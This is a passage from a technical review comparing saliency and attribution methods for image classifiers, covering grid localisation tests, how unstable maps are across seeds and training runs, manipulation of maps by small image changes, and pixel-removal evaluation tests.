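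The localisation score of a map is the share of its positive credit that falls in the right cell:

Lᵢ = Σ A⁺(p) over the pixels in cell i / Σ A⁺(p) over all pixels

Here A⁺(p) is the map's value at pixel p if that value is positive, and 0 otherwise. A perfect map scores 1, and a map with its positive values spread evenly scores 1/4, or 1/n² for a grid of n × n photographs. Negative values don't count, so marking the other three photographs as evidence against the class doesn't lower the score. For Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient, however, Rao and colleagues took absolute values first.

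The study used 500 grids, built from photographs that the network had classified with at least 99 per cent confidence. The main networks were VGG19 and ResNet152, deeper relatives of VGG-16 and ResNet-50. *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, the earlier version of the study, used VGG11 and ResNet18 and did not include LRP.

### When the lapse is the classifier's own

The network computes class scores at many positions in the grid and averages them, so all four photographs can affect every score. In the grid with two dogs of different breeds, the dogs shared simple features, and the second dog influenced the score for the first dog's class. A map that highlights both dogs then loses points even though it correctly shows what influenced the score.

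Choosing only photographs that the model classifies confidently makes such cases rarer but doesn't exclude them. Suppose a photograph of a husky has a husky score of 12, a wolf score of 7 and much lower scores for everything else. Softmax gives "husky" a probability of 99.3 per cent, so the photograph qualifies. Its grid also contains a wolf with a wolf score of 12 and two pictures with wolf scores of 0. The four wolf scores add up to 19, and the husky contributes 7 of that. A faithful map of the grid's wolf score would therefore put 37 per cent of its credit on the husky, giving a localisation score of only 0.63.

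Arias-Duart, Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues (2021), in *Focus! Rating XAI Methods and Finding Biases*, use such lapses to look for faults in the classifier. In a grid of peacocks and iguanas, the Grad-CAM map for "peacock" also highlighted an iguana's head. Iguanas have a round shield on the jowl that resembles the eyespots on a peacock's feathers. In another grid, where the shields were hardly visible, the peacocks received 82 per cent of the credit, up from 49 per cent in the first. The resemblance is a plausible explanation, but nobody covered the shield to see whether the peacock score dropped.

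### Photographs that cannot affect the score

Rao and colleagues removed this ambiguity by changing the network. In DiFull, their disconnected version of the test, each photograph passes through the convolutional layers separately. Each cell also has its own classification head, which turns features into class scores. The head for the top left cell receives nothing from the other three, so any credit outside that cell must be wrong. A grey patch would not guarantee this, because a network can respond to the patch itself.

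The grids also have photographs of the same class, such as wolf, in the top left and bottom right cells. A method that highlights everything that looks like a wolf, whether or not the network used it, would mark both photographs.

Guided Backpropagation, the plain gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and LRP all scored almost perfectly on these grids. The design makes this result nearly inevitable, because a backward signal can't cross a connection whose weight is zero. Guided Backpropagation would pass even if it only copied the edges of the connected photograph. Rao and colleagues therefore treat the test as a coarse check that every faithful method should pass, but that can't be used to judge the map inside the right cell.

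Grad-CAM failed this test. It gives each feature map a single weight for the whole grid, so if a feature map responds to ears and the ears in the connected photograph raise the score, Grad-CAM also highlights the ears in the disconnected photograph. The disconnected photograph cannot affect the score, so highlighting it is an error that can't be explained the way the two-dog result could.

### Why gradients scatter over the ordinary grid

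The methods differed much more on the ordinary grid. In pixel-level maps, Guided Backpropagation, the plain gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients put positive credit outside the right cell nearly as readily as inside it. LRP scored high on both networks. This version used the epsilon rule in the fully connected layers, the z-plus rule in the convolutional layers and the special pixel rule in the first layer.

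For the methods with signed values, some of the gap arises because the test discards negative values before adding. Suppose that neighbouring pixels have values of +5 and −3 in the correct cell, and +4 and −4 in the other three. Each pair adds up to 2 in the correct cell and 0 in the others, so the map does contain the correct answer. With the negative values discarded, however, the score is 5/(5 + 3·4), or 0.29. If we average each pair first, the score is 1.

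Rao and colleagues did something similar by blurring the finished maps. On VGG19, Integrated Gradients with a blur of about 64 pixels (on grids 448 pixels wide) localised better than Grad-CAM. Blurring also helped gradient times input on VGG19, but not on ResNet152. They suspected the cause was ResNet152's batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's signals and centres them around zero, making the sign of an individual contribution nearly arbitrary. In support of this, a VGG19 with batch normalisation behaved like ResNet152.

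A gradient can score at chance level even when it measures sensitivity correctly. ResNet152 averages its last convolutional layer over all positions and then applies a linear classifier, so a small increase in a given feature has the same effect on the class score wherever it occurs. The gradient at that layer is therefore identical in all four cells, and its localisation score is 0.25. It contains no information about where the features were. Multiplying the gradient by the activations adds that information, and gradient times input localises very well at the same layer.

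### What the grids say about SmoothGrad and LIME

Rao and colleagues tested variants of SmoothGrad that averaged either Integrated Gradients or gradient times input over 15 noisy copies of each grid. They used VGG11 and ResNet18 and chose the best noise level between 1 and 30 per cent. Blurring a single map gave clearly better localisation, except for gradient times input on ResNet18, and required far less computation. Smilkov and colleagues saw the maps stabilise at about 50 copies, so using only 15 makes the comparison somewhat unfavourable to SmoothGrad.

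Arias-Duart and colleagues tested SmoothGrad on plain gradients, along with LRP and LIME. Two of the four photographs in each of their grids belong to the class in question, so the chance level is 0.5. They also count only positive credit, and their LRP uses the same combination of rules. These are some of the average scores:

| Pictures and network | SmoothGrad | LRP | LIME | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
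| Cats and dogs, VGG-16 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Cats and dogs, ResNet-18 | 0.50 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Artworks, VGG-16 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Artworks, ResNet-18 | 0.53 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| ImageNet, VGG-16 | 0.54 | 0.79 | not tested | 0.84 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 0.58 | 0.88 | not tested | 0.88 |

SmoothGrad scored close to chance throughout, which makes it a poor choice for finding the photograph that supports a class. Arias-Duart and colleagues go too far, however, in calling its maps nearly random with respect to the model. Changing a dog's pixels can alter the cat score as much as changing a cat's pixels does, and a sensitivity map should then mark both animals.

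LIME did very well on cats and dogs, where the networks were at least 96 per cent accurate, and less well on artworks, where accuracy was about 80 per cent. On the artworks, its scores also varied more from grid to grid than any other method's. LRP had its lowest average, 0.60, with VGG-16 on indoor scenes. The network may be part of the reason, since an inaccurate network may use the wrong photographs, but it can't be the whole reason, because Grad-CAM scored 0.82 on the same network.

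Rao and colleagues tested two other methods that alter the picture, Occlusion and RISE, instead of LIME and SHAP. Occlusion slides a grey square over the grid and records how the score changes. RISE applies 1,000 random masks and weights each by the network's output. Occlusion was nearly perfect on the disconnected grid, as expected, because covering a disconnected photograph doesn't change the score. RISE did poorly on both grids because an irrelevant pixel gets credit whenever a mask leaves it visible alongside a relevant one. LIME and Kernel SHAP may not share this weakness, because they fit a linear model to separate the effects of patches that appear together.

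### Comparing methods at the same depth

Grad-CAM scores well on the ordinary grid partly because its task is easier. It normally explains only the few steps from the last convolutional layer to the class score. By that layer, the network has already turned pixels into features such as ears and wheels. Guided Backpropagation and LRP normally explain every layer down to the pixels.

To compare the methods fairly, Rao and colleagues split each network in two, treated the lower part as fixed preprocessing, and used every method to explain the upper part. They split the networks at the pixels, at a middle layer and at the last convolutional layer, then checked the trend at further depths in seven networks.

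Integrated Gradients and gradient times input localised about as well as Grad-CAM at the last layer, while Grad-CAM did very poorly at the input pixels. Much of the apparent difference between these methods therefore comes from the layer at which people apply them. Guided Backpropagation is an exception on most of the networks, including ResNet152, because it gives the same uniform map as the gradient at the last layer.

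A map from the last layer is reasonable for a user who only wants to know which animal mattered, but it is coarse and leaves most of the network unexplained. Software stretches the map over the photograph as if each feature came from the pixels directly beneath it, although earlier layers may have used pixels from a wider area.

### How gamma changes LRP's rank

LRP was the only method that scored high at every depth, but this depended on the propagation rule. Rao and colleagues repeated the test with the gamma rule in the convolutional layers, which gives extra weight to positive contributions:

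| Value of γ | Localisation on the ordinary grid |
|---|---|
| 0, 0.001 and 0.01 | Poor, especially at the pixels |
| 0.1 and 0.25 | High at all depths |
| No upper limit (z-plus) | High at all depths |

LRP would rank first with γ set to the common value of 0.25, but among the weak methods with γ set to 0.01.

Rao and colleagues attribute the jump to the signs of the relevance. Suppose LRP has reached the last convolutional layer and assigned +3 to the correct cell and −1 to each of the other three. With the z-plus rule, relevance keeps its sign down to the pixels, so all the positive relevance ends up in the correct cell and the score is 1. With γ at 0, the +3 may become +8 and −5 at the pixels, and each −1 may become +4 and −5. Each cell's total is unchanged, but the score is now 8/(8 + 3·4), or 0.4.

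LRP's high score at the pixels thus comes mostly from the last layer, where several methods do well. It is weak evidence that LRP follows the computation in the layers below, since the best-scoring rules suppress negative contributions there. This agrees with Sixt and colleagues, who found that on VGG-16 the class can change which regions LRP highlights but not the detail within them. On ResNet-50, they found that LRP lost the class information more completely, which is harder to reconcile with its good scores on ResNet152. Relevance may mix less in a grid because the cells are farther apart than two animals in one photograph.

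### Two networks that compute the same function

If two networks give the same output for every possible input, it seems reasonable to expect the same map from both. Sundararajan and colleagues made this an axiom, implementation invariance. The gradient, SmoothGrad, LIME and Kernel SHAP satisfy it (apart from random variation), because they depend only on the function the network computes. LRP does not satisfy it, because its maps also depend on how the network is built.

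Rao and colleagues construct an extreme case of this with a disconnected grid. They insert a linear layer before the classification head. Most of its units pass on the features of the connected photograph. One unit adds up the features from the three disconnected photographs, and another computes the negative of that sum. Both feed into the next layer with equal weights, so they cancel and no output changes.

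Suppose the connected photograph contributes 4 to a class score and the disconnected features add up to 96. One extra unit adds the 96 and another subtracts it, so the score is 4 + 96 − 96 = 4. The z-plus rule uses only the positive contributions, 4 and 96, so it assigns 96 per cent of the relevance to photographs that have no influence on the score. It assigned them no relevance in the original network. The basic rule would assign +96 and −96 to the two extra units, and these would cancel at the layer below.

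Batch normalisation raises the same problem in ordinary networks. Suppose two inputs contribute 5 and −4 to a unit, for a total of 1, and the normalisation step multiplies this by −1 and adds 2, which gives 1. If a program passes relevance through the normalisation step unchanged and then applies z-plus, the first input gets all the relevance. The two steps can also be merged into one layer with contributions of −5 and 4 and a constant of 2. The output is the same, but z-plus now gives all the relevance to the second input.

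In *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search*, Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues (2022) recommend merging normalisation into the neighbouring layer before using LRP, as Rao and colleagues did. They found that merging generally improved the maps, though how much depended on the quality measure. Merging consecutive linear layers would also eliminate the effect of the two extra units in the example, because their weights would add up to zero. Merging would not work if a ReLU followed the two units' sums, which could still be made to cancel. Converting networks to a standard form makes their LRP maps comparable, but it doesn't prove that the resulting maps are right.

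A small example contradicts Pahde and colleagues, who count Guided Backpropagation among the invariant methods. A network that outputs its input x computes the same function as one that outputs ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). At x = −2, the gradient is 1 in both networks. Guided Backpropagation gives 1 in the first network but 0 in the second, because it sets the negative signal passed back to the only active unit to zero.

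### The last layer's training can matter more than the method

Any method that explains a class score can give different explanations for two networks that make identical predictions. Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between class scores, so adding the same amount to every score changes no prediction. In *How to Probe*, Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025) added the same set of weights to every class in a network's last layer. The predictions stayed the same for every picture, but LRP's localisation score was 65.7 per cent with one version of the network and 11.9 per cent with the other. Their grids contain nine photographs, so chance is 11.1 per cent.

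This example doesn't violate implementation invariance, because the class scores differ and a faithful map of a score should change with it. But the usual training leaves part of each score arbitrary. Gairola and colleagues therefore also trained the last layer of a ResNet-50 with binary cross-entropy, keeping the other layers frozen. This loss is computed separately for each class, so it penalises an amount added to the scores of all the wrong classes. With features from DINO, a method of training without labels, LRP's score on the grids rose from 52 to 92 per cent, while the classifier's accuracy fell from 71.2 to 70.6 per cent. LIME's scores also rose, and Guided Backpropagation's showed no clear trend.

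When the network had learned its features through ordinary training on labelled pictures, LRP scored 9 per cent after the usual training of the last layer and 32 per cent after the alternative. The lower score is below chance, although Rao and colleagues had found LRP the best method on ResNet152 and both groups used rules that favour positive contributions. Doing best on one network therefore doesn't guarantee that LRP will do well on another, even one of the same family.

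## Changing a seed, a setting or the training run

Gairola and colleagues changed LRP's maps by altering a network's class scores. Much smaller changes can also alter a map. Running LIME twice on the same photograph and classifier may produce two different maps, and the difference doesn't come from the classifier.

### One match stick, twelve maps

ResNet-50 labelled an ImageNet photograph "match stick" with a probability of 0.535. In *SAM*, Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) explained this prediction using four methods, with three values of one setting for each, and got 12 different maps. LIME's map changed when they changed only the random seed, which determines which superpixels LIME switches off in each copy of the image. SmoothGrad's map became smoother as they increased the number of noisy copies.

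They then measured these effects on 1,735 ImageNet photographs. The classifiers were GoogLeNet, ResNet-50 and a "robust" version of each, trained on pictures with small alterations chosen to cause mistakes. For LIME with 50 superpixels, they compared the map from one seed with the maps from four others. For SmoothGrad, they compared the map from 50 copies with maps from 100 to 800 copies. The table gives the average structural similarity (SSIM), which is 1 for identical maps.

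| Classifier | LIME, different seeds | SmoothGrad, different numbers of copies |
|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| GoogLeNet, robust | 0.71 | 0.96 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.56 | 0.79 |
| ResNet-50, robust | 0.67 | 0.98 |

The study did not include SHAP, and it covered LRP only through gradient times input.

LIME's instability is ordinary sampling error. Suppose the classifier's outputs for the altered copies scatter around LIME's linear model with a standard deviation of 0.1. With 1,000 equally weighted copies, each coefficient then has a random error of about 2·0.1/√1000, or 0.006. A superpixel with a true coefficient of 0.05 will stay near the top in every run, but superpixels with coefficients around 0.002 will change rank from run to run. Halving the error takes four times as many copies. *Which LIME should I trust?*, a 2025 survey of LIME's variants, describes S-LIME, which estimates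 how many copies a stable explanation needs.

*Inpainting Insights* (Lindl, Chaves and Garreau, 2026) found much better agreement between runs. It ran LIME ten times on each of 100 ImageNet photographs, keeping the superpixels fixed. The superpixel rankings had a Kendall's W of 0.889 on a scale from 0 to 1, which corresponds to an average rank correlation of about 0.88 between two runs. The two studies used different networks, superpixels and fills, but the choice of measure probably explains part of the difference too. SSIM drops sharply when small scores change sign. On a map scaled from −1 to 1, a superpixel that goes from 0.05 to −0.05 gets a local SSIM of about −0.85, although hardly any viewer would notice the change. LIME's top superpixels are therefore probably more repeatable than an SSIM of 0.56 suggests, but those with scores near zero are not worth interpreting.

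Bansal and colleagues agree with Smilkov and colleagues that SmoothGrad's maps can look stable beyond 50 noisy copies of the image, but they found that individual pixels still varied. If the noise in a single copy's gradient map has 50 times the variance of the stable part, two independent maps that each average 50 copies have a correlation of 0.5. The correlation rises to 0.94 when each map averages 800 copies.

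Scores averaged over a whole dataset hide the variation between seeds. When Bansal and colleagues changed LIME's seed on ResNet-50, the error in locating the object averaged 0.30, with a standard deviation of 0.16 for a single photograph. Across 1,735 photographs, such variations largely cancel. Two laboratories using different seeds could therefore get nearly the same benchmark score for LIME but produce different maps of the same scan. In one test of accuracy, changing the number of superpixels changed the dataset's average score 130 times as much as changing the seed did.

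### Classifiers trained to resist noise

The robust classifiers gave much steadier gradient maps. When Bansal and colleagues added noise to the photographs, the rank correlation between the maps with and without noise was about 36 times as high for the robust classifiers as for the ordinary ones. This makes sense because training a classifier to ignore tiny changes makes its score vary smoothly around each picture. LIME did not benefit consistently across the similarity measures, perhaps because the robust classifiers were trained on small pixel changes but not on images with missing superpixels.

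*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) confirms on smaller datasets that robust training makes maps sparser and more stable under noise, but describes them as sometimes brittle. Smoothing the network's feature maps as well gave better results. Robust training also lowers accuracy, which fell from 75.6 to 56.3 per cent for ResNet-50 and from 68.9 to 50.9 per cent for GoogLeNet. Like any retraining, it produces a different classifier from the one that needed explaining.

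### Thirty training runs

Training a network also involves chance, since the weights start at random values and the pictures arrive in random order. Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023), in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, trained 30 copies of ResNet-18 on Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes. The copies were about equally accurate, at 87.4 to 89.1 per cent. They did the same with two other networks, then computed the average map over the 30 copies for each picture and the standard deviation at each pixel. Their signal-to-noise ratio is

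SNR = ‖average map‖ / ‖standard deviations‖

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squares over all pixels. A ratio below 1 means that the part of the map that varies between training runs is larger than the part they share. If r is the ratio, maps from two runs have an expected cosine similarity of roughly r²/(1 + r²), where 1 means the same pattern and 0 means unrelated patterns. The last column applies this formula to ResNet-18.

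| Method | SNR, VGG19 | SNR, ResNet-18 | SNR, ResNet-101 | Similarity of two ResNet-18 maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.44 | about 0.25 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.47 | about 0.3 |
| LIME | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.98 | about 0.5 |
| SHAP | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.33 | about 0.1 |
| Grad-CAM, last layer | 1.37 | 2.36 | 3.17 | about 0.85 |

SHAP varied most. Even pure noise would score about 0.18, because averaging over 30 networks doesn't remove it completely. SHAP also varied most on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, with ratios between 0.25 and 0.37.

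These numbers don't rank the methods by faithfulness. Woerl and colleagues suggest that a method might score low because it responds closely to what each network uses. Grad-CAM's coarse maps and LIME's superpixels, whose outlines are the same for every network, leave less room for variation. The SmoothGrad row comes from averaging Integrated Gradients rather than plain gradients. The SmoothGrad and LIME rows both cover only 50 pictures, and the LIME ratio may also include noise from the randomly altered copies LIME makes of each picture.

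Random starting weights are only part of the cause. The ratio for the gradient was 0.83 when all the copies of ResNet-18 started from the same weights and 0.69 when they started from different ones. In experiments on pictures of clothing, wider layers raised the ratio, while extra layers and nonlinear steps such as ReLU lowered it.

### An error, or a different classifier?

If changing LIME's seed changes its map, at least one of the maps must contain an error, because the classifier hasn't changed. Retraining produces a new classifier, which can give the same label using different features. If one classifier recognises huskies by their ears and another by their tails, faithful maps of the two should differ.

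For the plain gradient, differences between training runs come entirely from differences in how the networks respond, because the gradient correctly gives each network's response to a tiny change in the image. The clothing experiments fit this explanation, since the ratio was highest for the simplest networks, in which every training run heads towards the same solution. The result is less clear for LIME and SHAP, whose maps can also vary because of sampling or the unnatural pictures they create.

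Editing the picture could show, in individual cases, whether a difference between two networks' maps reflects a real difference between the networks. If only the first network's map highlights the ears, covering them should lower the first network's score more than the second's. Jain and colleagues' comparison of LIME maps was a test of this kind. ResNet-50's own map did no better than another ResNet-50's, so the differences between the maps did not seem to reflect real ones between the networks, although the black squares make this conclusion tentative.

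Re Depaolini and Hasson kept each network's feature layers fixed and retrained only the few layers on top, ten times per network. LIME and Grad-CAM maps were typically stable across these runs, which suggests that much of the variation between full training runs comes from the features that each run learns. The problem affects vision transformers as well as CNNs. In one experiment, *The Explainability Illusion* (2026) reports three different patterns of explanation from three seeds and the same training data.

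Woerl and colleagues conclude that the varying maps must at times be incomplete, though not necessarily wrong. A map may be incomplete for researchers who use a classifier to study the world, for example to learn which features of a tissue sample predict a cancer's growth, because one network's map may show only some of those features. The same map could still be complete for a developer who wants to know how that particular network decides.

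### The same picture in different numbers

In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) subtracted 1 from every pixel in images of handwritten digits, so that brightness ran from −1 to 0 instead of from 0 to 1. They adjusted the constants in the network's first layer to compensate. The original and adjusted networks had identical weights and gave identical outputs, with an accuracy of 98.3 per cent.

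In the toy network, the same change turns the input (2, 1) into (1, 0) and the hidden units into a = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + 2) and b = ReLU(x₁ − x₂). The unit values (a = 3, b = 1), the score of 2, the gradient (0, 2) and the Guided Backpropagation result (1, 1) all stay the same. But basic LRP now gives (0, 0) instead of (0, 2), because x₂ is now zero and can't receive any relevance. The new constant in unit a receives the full relevance of 2.

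On the digits too, the maps from the gradient and Guided Backpropagation did not change, while those from gradient times input and LRP with a reference point of zero did. SmoothGrad behaved like the method it averaged, so it was stable with plain gradients and unstable with LRP. Integrated Gradients changed with a baseline of zero but not with a baseline set to the darkest pixel value. The darkest-pixel baseline also failed when Kindermans and colleagues added a checkerboard to every picture and compensated for it in the first layer. The checkerboard then appeared in the map, although it had no effect on the output.

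The maps differ after the uniform shift more because a baseline of zero is ambiguous than because the method is faulty. Zero means black in one encoding and white in the other, so the method compares the digit with a different picture in each case. The same would happen with LIME or SHAP if a program filled hidden areas with the number zero instead of a named colour. LRP can avoid the problem by using its special pixel rule in the first layer, because the brightness limits in that rule shift with the picture. Many programs subtract the average colour of the training pictures before classifying, which makes zero a shade of grey. Readers therefore can't tell what a "zero baseline" means unless the study also describes how it prepared the pictures.

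### Different maps for nearly identical pictures

Almost invisible changes to the picture itself can transform the map. In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) altered a photograph of a dog so that its map resembled that of a cat photograph. They did this for 100 pictures per method on VGG-16, with Guided Backpropagation, z-plus LRP and four other methods. The predicted class never changed, and the network's outputs typically moved by about 0.001. Results were comparable on three other networks. Dombrowski and colleagues did not test LIME or SHAP, but Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo (2025), in *EXIAA*, later changed Deep SHAP maps with small alterations to the picture, on a CNN and a vision transformer.

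These are worst cases, because the experimenters searched for harmful changes. Random noise of the same size would usually alter the maps less. Still, the results show that two pictures can look the same and get the same prediction but have dissimilar maps.

Dombrowski and colleagues explain the effect by curvature. All pictures with the same class score form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. Where the surface bends sharply, a short step along it changes the gradient's direction a lot. They proved that this change is at most the greatest curvature times the distance travelled along the surface. In ReLU networks, the surface is made of flat pieces joined at sharp corners, where the curvature has no limit.

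The toy network has such a corner where x₁ equals x₂. At (1.01, 1) the score is 2 and the gradient is (0, 2). At (0.99, 1) the score is 1.99 and the gradient is (1, 1). Each map correctly describes how tiny changes to its own input affect the score, so the gradient is faithful here but fragile. This defence doesn't apply to Guided Backpropagation and z-plus LRP, because they don't measure sensitivity. The proof doesn't cover them either, so the evidence about them comes from the experiments.

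Rounding off the corners while computing the map restored the original maps for all six methods and left the prediction unchanged. This takes one backward pass, whereas SmoothGrad needs many for similar protection. With noise of 0.5, SmoothGrad's maps at the two toy inputs barely differ, at about (0.49, 1.51) and (0.51, 1.49). Someone who knows about the smoothing can still try to manipulate the smoothed map, but Dombrowski and colleagues found this much harder.

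### What averaging can cure

Averaging the maps from many randomly altered copies of an image reduces random variation around a long-run average map, but it doesn't make that average correct. Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025), in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, studied how quickly the averages settle when the copies differ by random noise or colour changes. For both LRP and gradients, the error relative to the long-run average shrinks in proportion to 1/√m, where m is the number of copies.

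LRP's advantage is that, under the z-plus rule, the bound on its error does not depend on the network's weights, whereas the corresponding bound for gradients grows with them. If the total relevance is 1, the rule gives every pixel a value between 0 and 1. A general bound on averages then guarantees, with a probability of 95 per cent, that averaging the maps from 185 copies of the network brings a given pixel within 0.1 of its long-run average. That margin is useless for reading the map of a 224 by 224 picture, in which about 50,000 pixels share the total of 1. For the alpha-beta rule with α = 2 in a network of 16 layers, the guaranteed range of values is about 3 billion wide, rather than 1.

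For each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, Binder and colleagues made two separate averages of the explanation maps for noisy copies and measured the distance between them. On ResNet-50, with 50 noisy copies in each average, the distance was typically 546 times as large for squared gradients as for z-plus LRP. Most of this gap came from a difference in units. After they scaled the maps to the same overall size, the distance for squared gradients was 2.6 times that for z-plus LRP and 1.1 times that for LRP with the alpha-beta rule. On a vision transformer, the two gradient averages agreed better than the two from LRP with the gamma rule.

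LRP with the z-plus rule therefore needs fewer copies to produce a repeatable map, but averaging doesn't fix the map's other faults. If the maps for "cat" and "dog" are nearly the same, their averages will be too. Binder and colleagues attribute the small change in LRP's maps when weights are scrambled to the same property that makes its averages settle quickly.

Averaging over noisy copies also does little to reduce differences between training runs. In *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, Ye and Farnia (2024) trained two ResNet-50 networks on separate sets of 500,000 ImageNet pictures. The two networks' gradient maps of a photograph shared about 57 of their 500 strongest pixels, and their SmoothGrad maps shared about 110. Adding more noise made the two networks' maps more alike, but also less like each network's own gradient. Ye and Farnia recommend less smoothing for finding out why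 a network made a mistake and more for studying the subject of the pictures.

Greater agreement between two networks' maps can mislead users. Bansal and colleagues compared ResNet-50's maps with the gradient maps of its robust version, a very different classifier. The average SSIM was 0.24 when they used the plain gradient for ResNet-50 and 0.38 when they used Guided Backpropagation. A user who saw the more similar maps could wrongly conclude that the two classifiers work in similar ways.

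Averaging maps over separately trained networks reduces the variation between runs. Woerl and colleagues calculate that averaging over 30 networks raises the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of about 5.5. This suits research on tissue samples, but the averaged map doesn't describe any single network, so a hospital can't use it to find out why its own network made a particular diagnosis.

### What a comparison must report

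A study that gives only the names of its methods can't be repeated. Readers also need these details:

| Part of the study | Details to report |
|---|---|
| Classifier | Exact trained weights, preparation of the pictures, class explained, and whether the method used the score or the probability |
| SmoothGrad | Amount of noise relative to the pixel range, number of copies, the map it averages, and whether it keeps signs, takes absolute values or squares |
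| Guided Backpropagation | Treatment of activation functions other than ReLU |
| LRP | Rule and parameters for every layer, and whether normalisation layers were merged |
| LIME | Superpixel algorithm and number of superpixels, fill, number of copies, weighting and regression settings |
| SHAP | Version, fill or background pictures, and number of runs |
| Display | Treatment of negative values, scaling and any cap on extreme values |

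A study should also report the random seed, but one seed is not enough. *Green LIME* (2025) calls instability the most frequent criticism of LIME and notes that setting the seed makes the results the same each time. This doesn't make the map more accurate, however. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) instead runs LIME several times with the same settings and reports the average rank correlation between all pairs of runs. Studies can do the same for SmoothGrad and for the versions of SHAP that use random samples. If a conclusion is about a type of network rather than one set of weights, the study also needs several training runs.

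## Removing the highlighted pixels

A map that stays the same from run to run can still highlight the wrong pixels. The usual check on ordinary photographs is to remove the pixels that the map ranks highest and see whether the classifier's output falls. These tests need no object outlines or planted artefacts, and most run on the same network that the map explains.

### Deletion and insertion

The deletion test replaces pixels with a fill, starting with those the map ranks highest, and records the classifier's output for the class after each step. The insertion test starts with an image that is all fill and restores the original pixels in the same order. Each test produces a curve, and the area under it is the map's score. A good map should have a small deletion area and a large insertion area.

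Suppose a photograph consists of four equal patches, which a map ranks in the order snow, ears, coat, sky. The probability of "wolf" might change like this:

| Share of the picture changed | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Insertion | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

If we join the points with straight lines, the deletion area is 0.25·(0.90/2 + 0.40 + 0.15 + 0.05 + 0.05/2), or 0.27. The insertion area is 0.68. Gevaert and colleagues point out that inserting the most important pixels first produces the same pictures as deleting the least important first, so a map with the opposite ranking would swap the two areas. Many papers subtract the deletion area from the insertion area, which gives 0.41 for the original map and −0.41 for its reverse.

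Both areas depend only on the ranking of the pixels, so squaring every value in a positive map changes neither, although it can greatly change a similarity score.

### When either feature is enough

As in *FunnyBirds*, removing one feature may not change the output when either of two features is enough to produce it. For example, if the probability of "wolf" is 0.90 when the snow or the ears are visible and 0.05 when neither is, removing only the snow or only the ears leaves it at 0.90.

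Continuing to the end helps in only one of the two tests. The table compares a complete map, which ranks the snow and the ears first, with an incomplete map, which ranks the snow first and the ears last. The second row is for a classifier that needs both features together.

| "Wolf" requires | Deletion, complete map | Deletion, incomplete map | Insertion, complete map | Insertion, incomplete map |
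|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow or ears | 0.37 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Snow and ears | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.58 | 0.16 |

Insertion can't detect that the ears are missing from the map when either feature is enough for the classification, and deletion can't detect it when both are necessary. A study that reports only one of the tests can therefore give an incomplete map a perfect score. Stopping early can also hide an omission. Gevaert and colleagues remove at most 15 per cent of the pixels to keep the pictures fairly natural, but the test may end before it reaches the second of two alternative features.

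In some pictures, evidence for a class appears almost everywhere. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (Klotz, Burgert and Demir, 2025) studies networks that label satellite images with classes such as farmland and forest. In one image, removing the top 10 per cent of pixels left the output for "agricultural land" at 0.98. The output was 0.64 after 50 per cent and 0.31 after 90 per cent. This slow fall doesn't necessarily mean the map is wrong, because any field that remains is still evidence of farmland. A class confined to one corner of the image would lose its evidence much sooner, so the score partly measures how much of the picture the class covers.

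### Damaged pictures and the choice of fill

Covering evidence for a class can raise the classifier's output for that class. When Klotz and colleagues placed a black rectangle over part of a field, the output for "agricultural land" rose from 0.90 to 0.99. The missingness bias that distorts LIME's maps also affects pixel-removal tests, since LIME and the tests both give the classifier partly erased images.

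The fill can determine which method scores best, even for a linear classifier. Suppose the score is 2x₁ + 5x₂ and the pixels are (4, 1). If removal sets a pixel to zero, removing x₁ lowers the score by 8 and removing x₂ lowers it by 5. Gradient times input, which is (8, 5), ranks the pixels correctly for this test. If removal instead adds random noise between 0 and 1, the average change is 1 for x₁ and 2.5 for x₂, so the plain gradient, (2, 5), ranks them correctly. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for linear models in general, a zero fill makes gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, Occlusion and RISE optimal, while uniform noise makes the gradient and SmoothGrad optimal.

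They then tested more than 15 methods on over 2,000 ImageNet photographs with ResNet-50. The deletion ranking changed greatly with the fill. The insertion ranking was much more stable, but that stability is misleading because insertion starts from a picture made entirely of fill and favours whichever method most quickly produces pictures like those the network is used to. About 80 per cent of the insertion score came from pictures far from natural ones, as measured by distance in the network's own features, while 80 per cent of the deletion score came from pictures that were still fairly natural.

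A neutral fill would remove the information without making the picture look unnatural, and the network would give every class nearly the same score for a picture made only of that fill. Picard and colleagues found no existing fill that met both conditions. Fills that removed more information also made the pictures less natural, and with most fills the network confidently recognised some class in a picture of pure fill. The researchers propose generating a fill for each network that leaves its second-to-last layer inactive, which improves the trade-off between removing information and keeping the picture natural.

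Two other studies found high correlations that seem to contradict these findings, but the correlations don't show that the ranking of methods stays the same. Vandersmissen and Oramas (2024), in *On the Coherency of Quantitative Evaluation of Visual Explanations*, found correlations between 0.78 and 0.97 when they changed the fill or removed small regions instead of pixels. Gevaert and colleagues also found mostly high correlations between fills, though only 0.54 between insertion with a constant colour and insertion with random values. Both studies calculated these correlations across photographs, for one method at a time. If a new fill added 0.1 to every SmoothGrad score and subtracted 0.1 from every LRP score, the correlation between the old and new scores would be 1 for each method, yet the two methods could swap places in the ranking.

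### Retraining the classifier after removal

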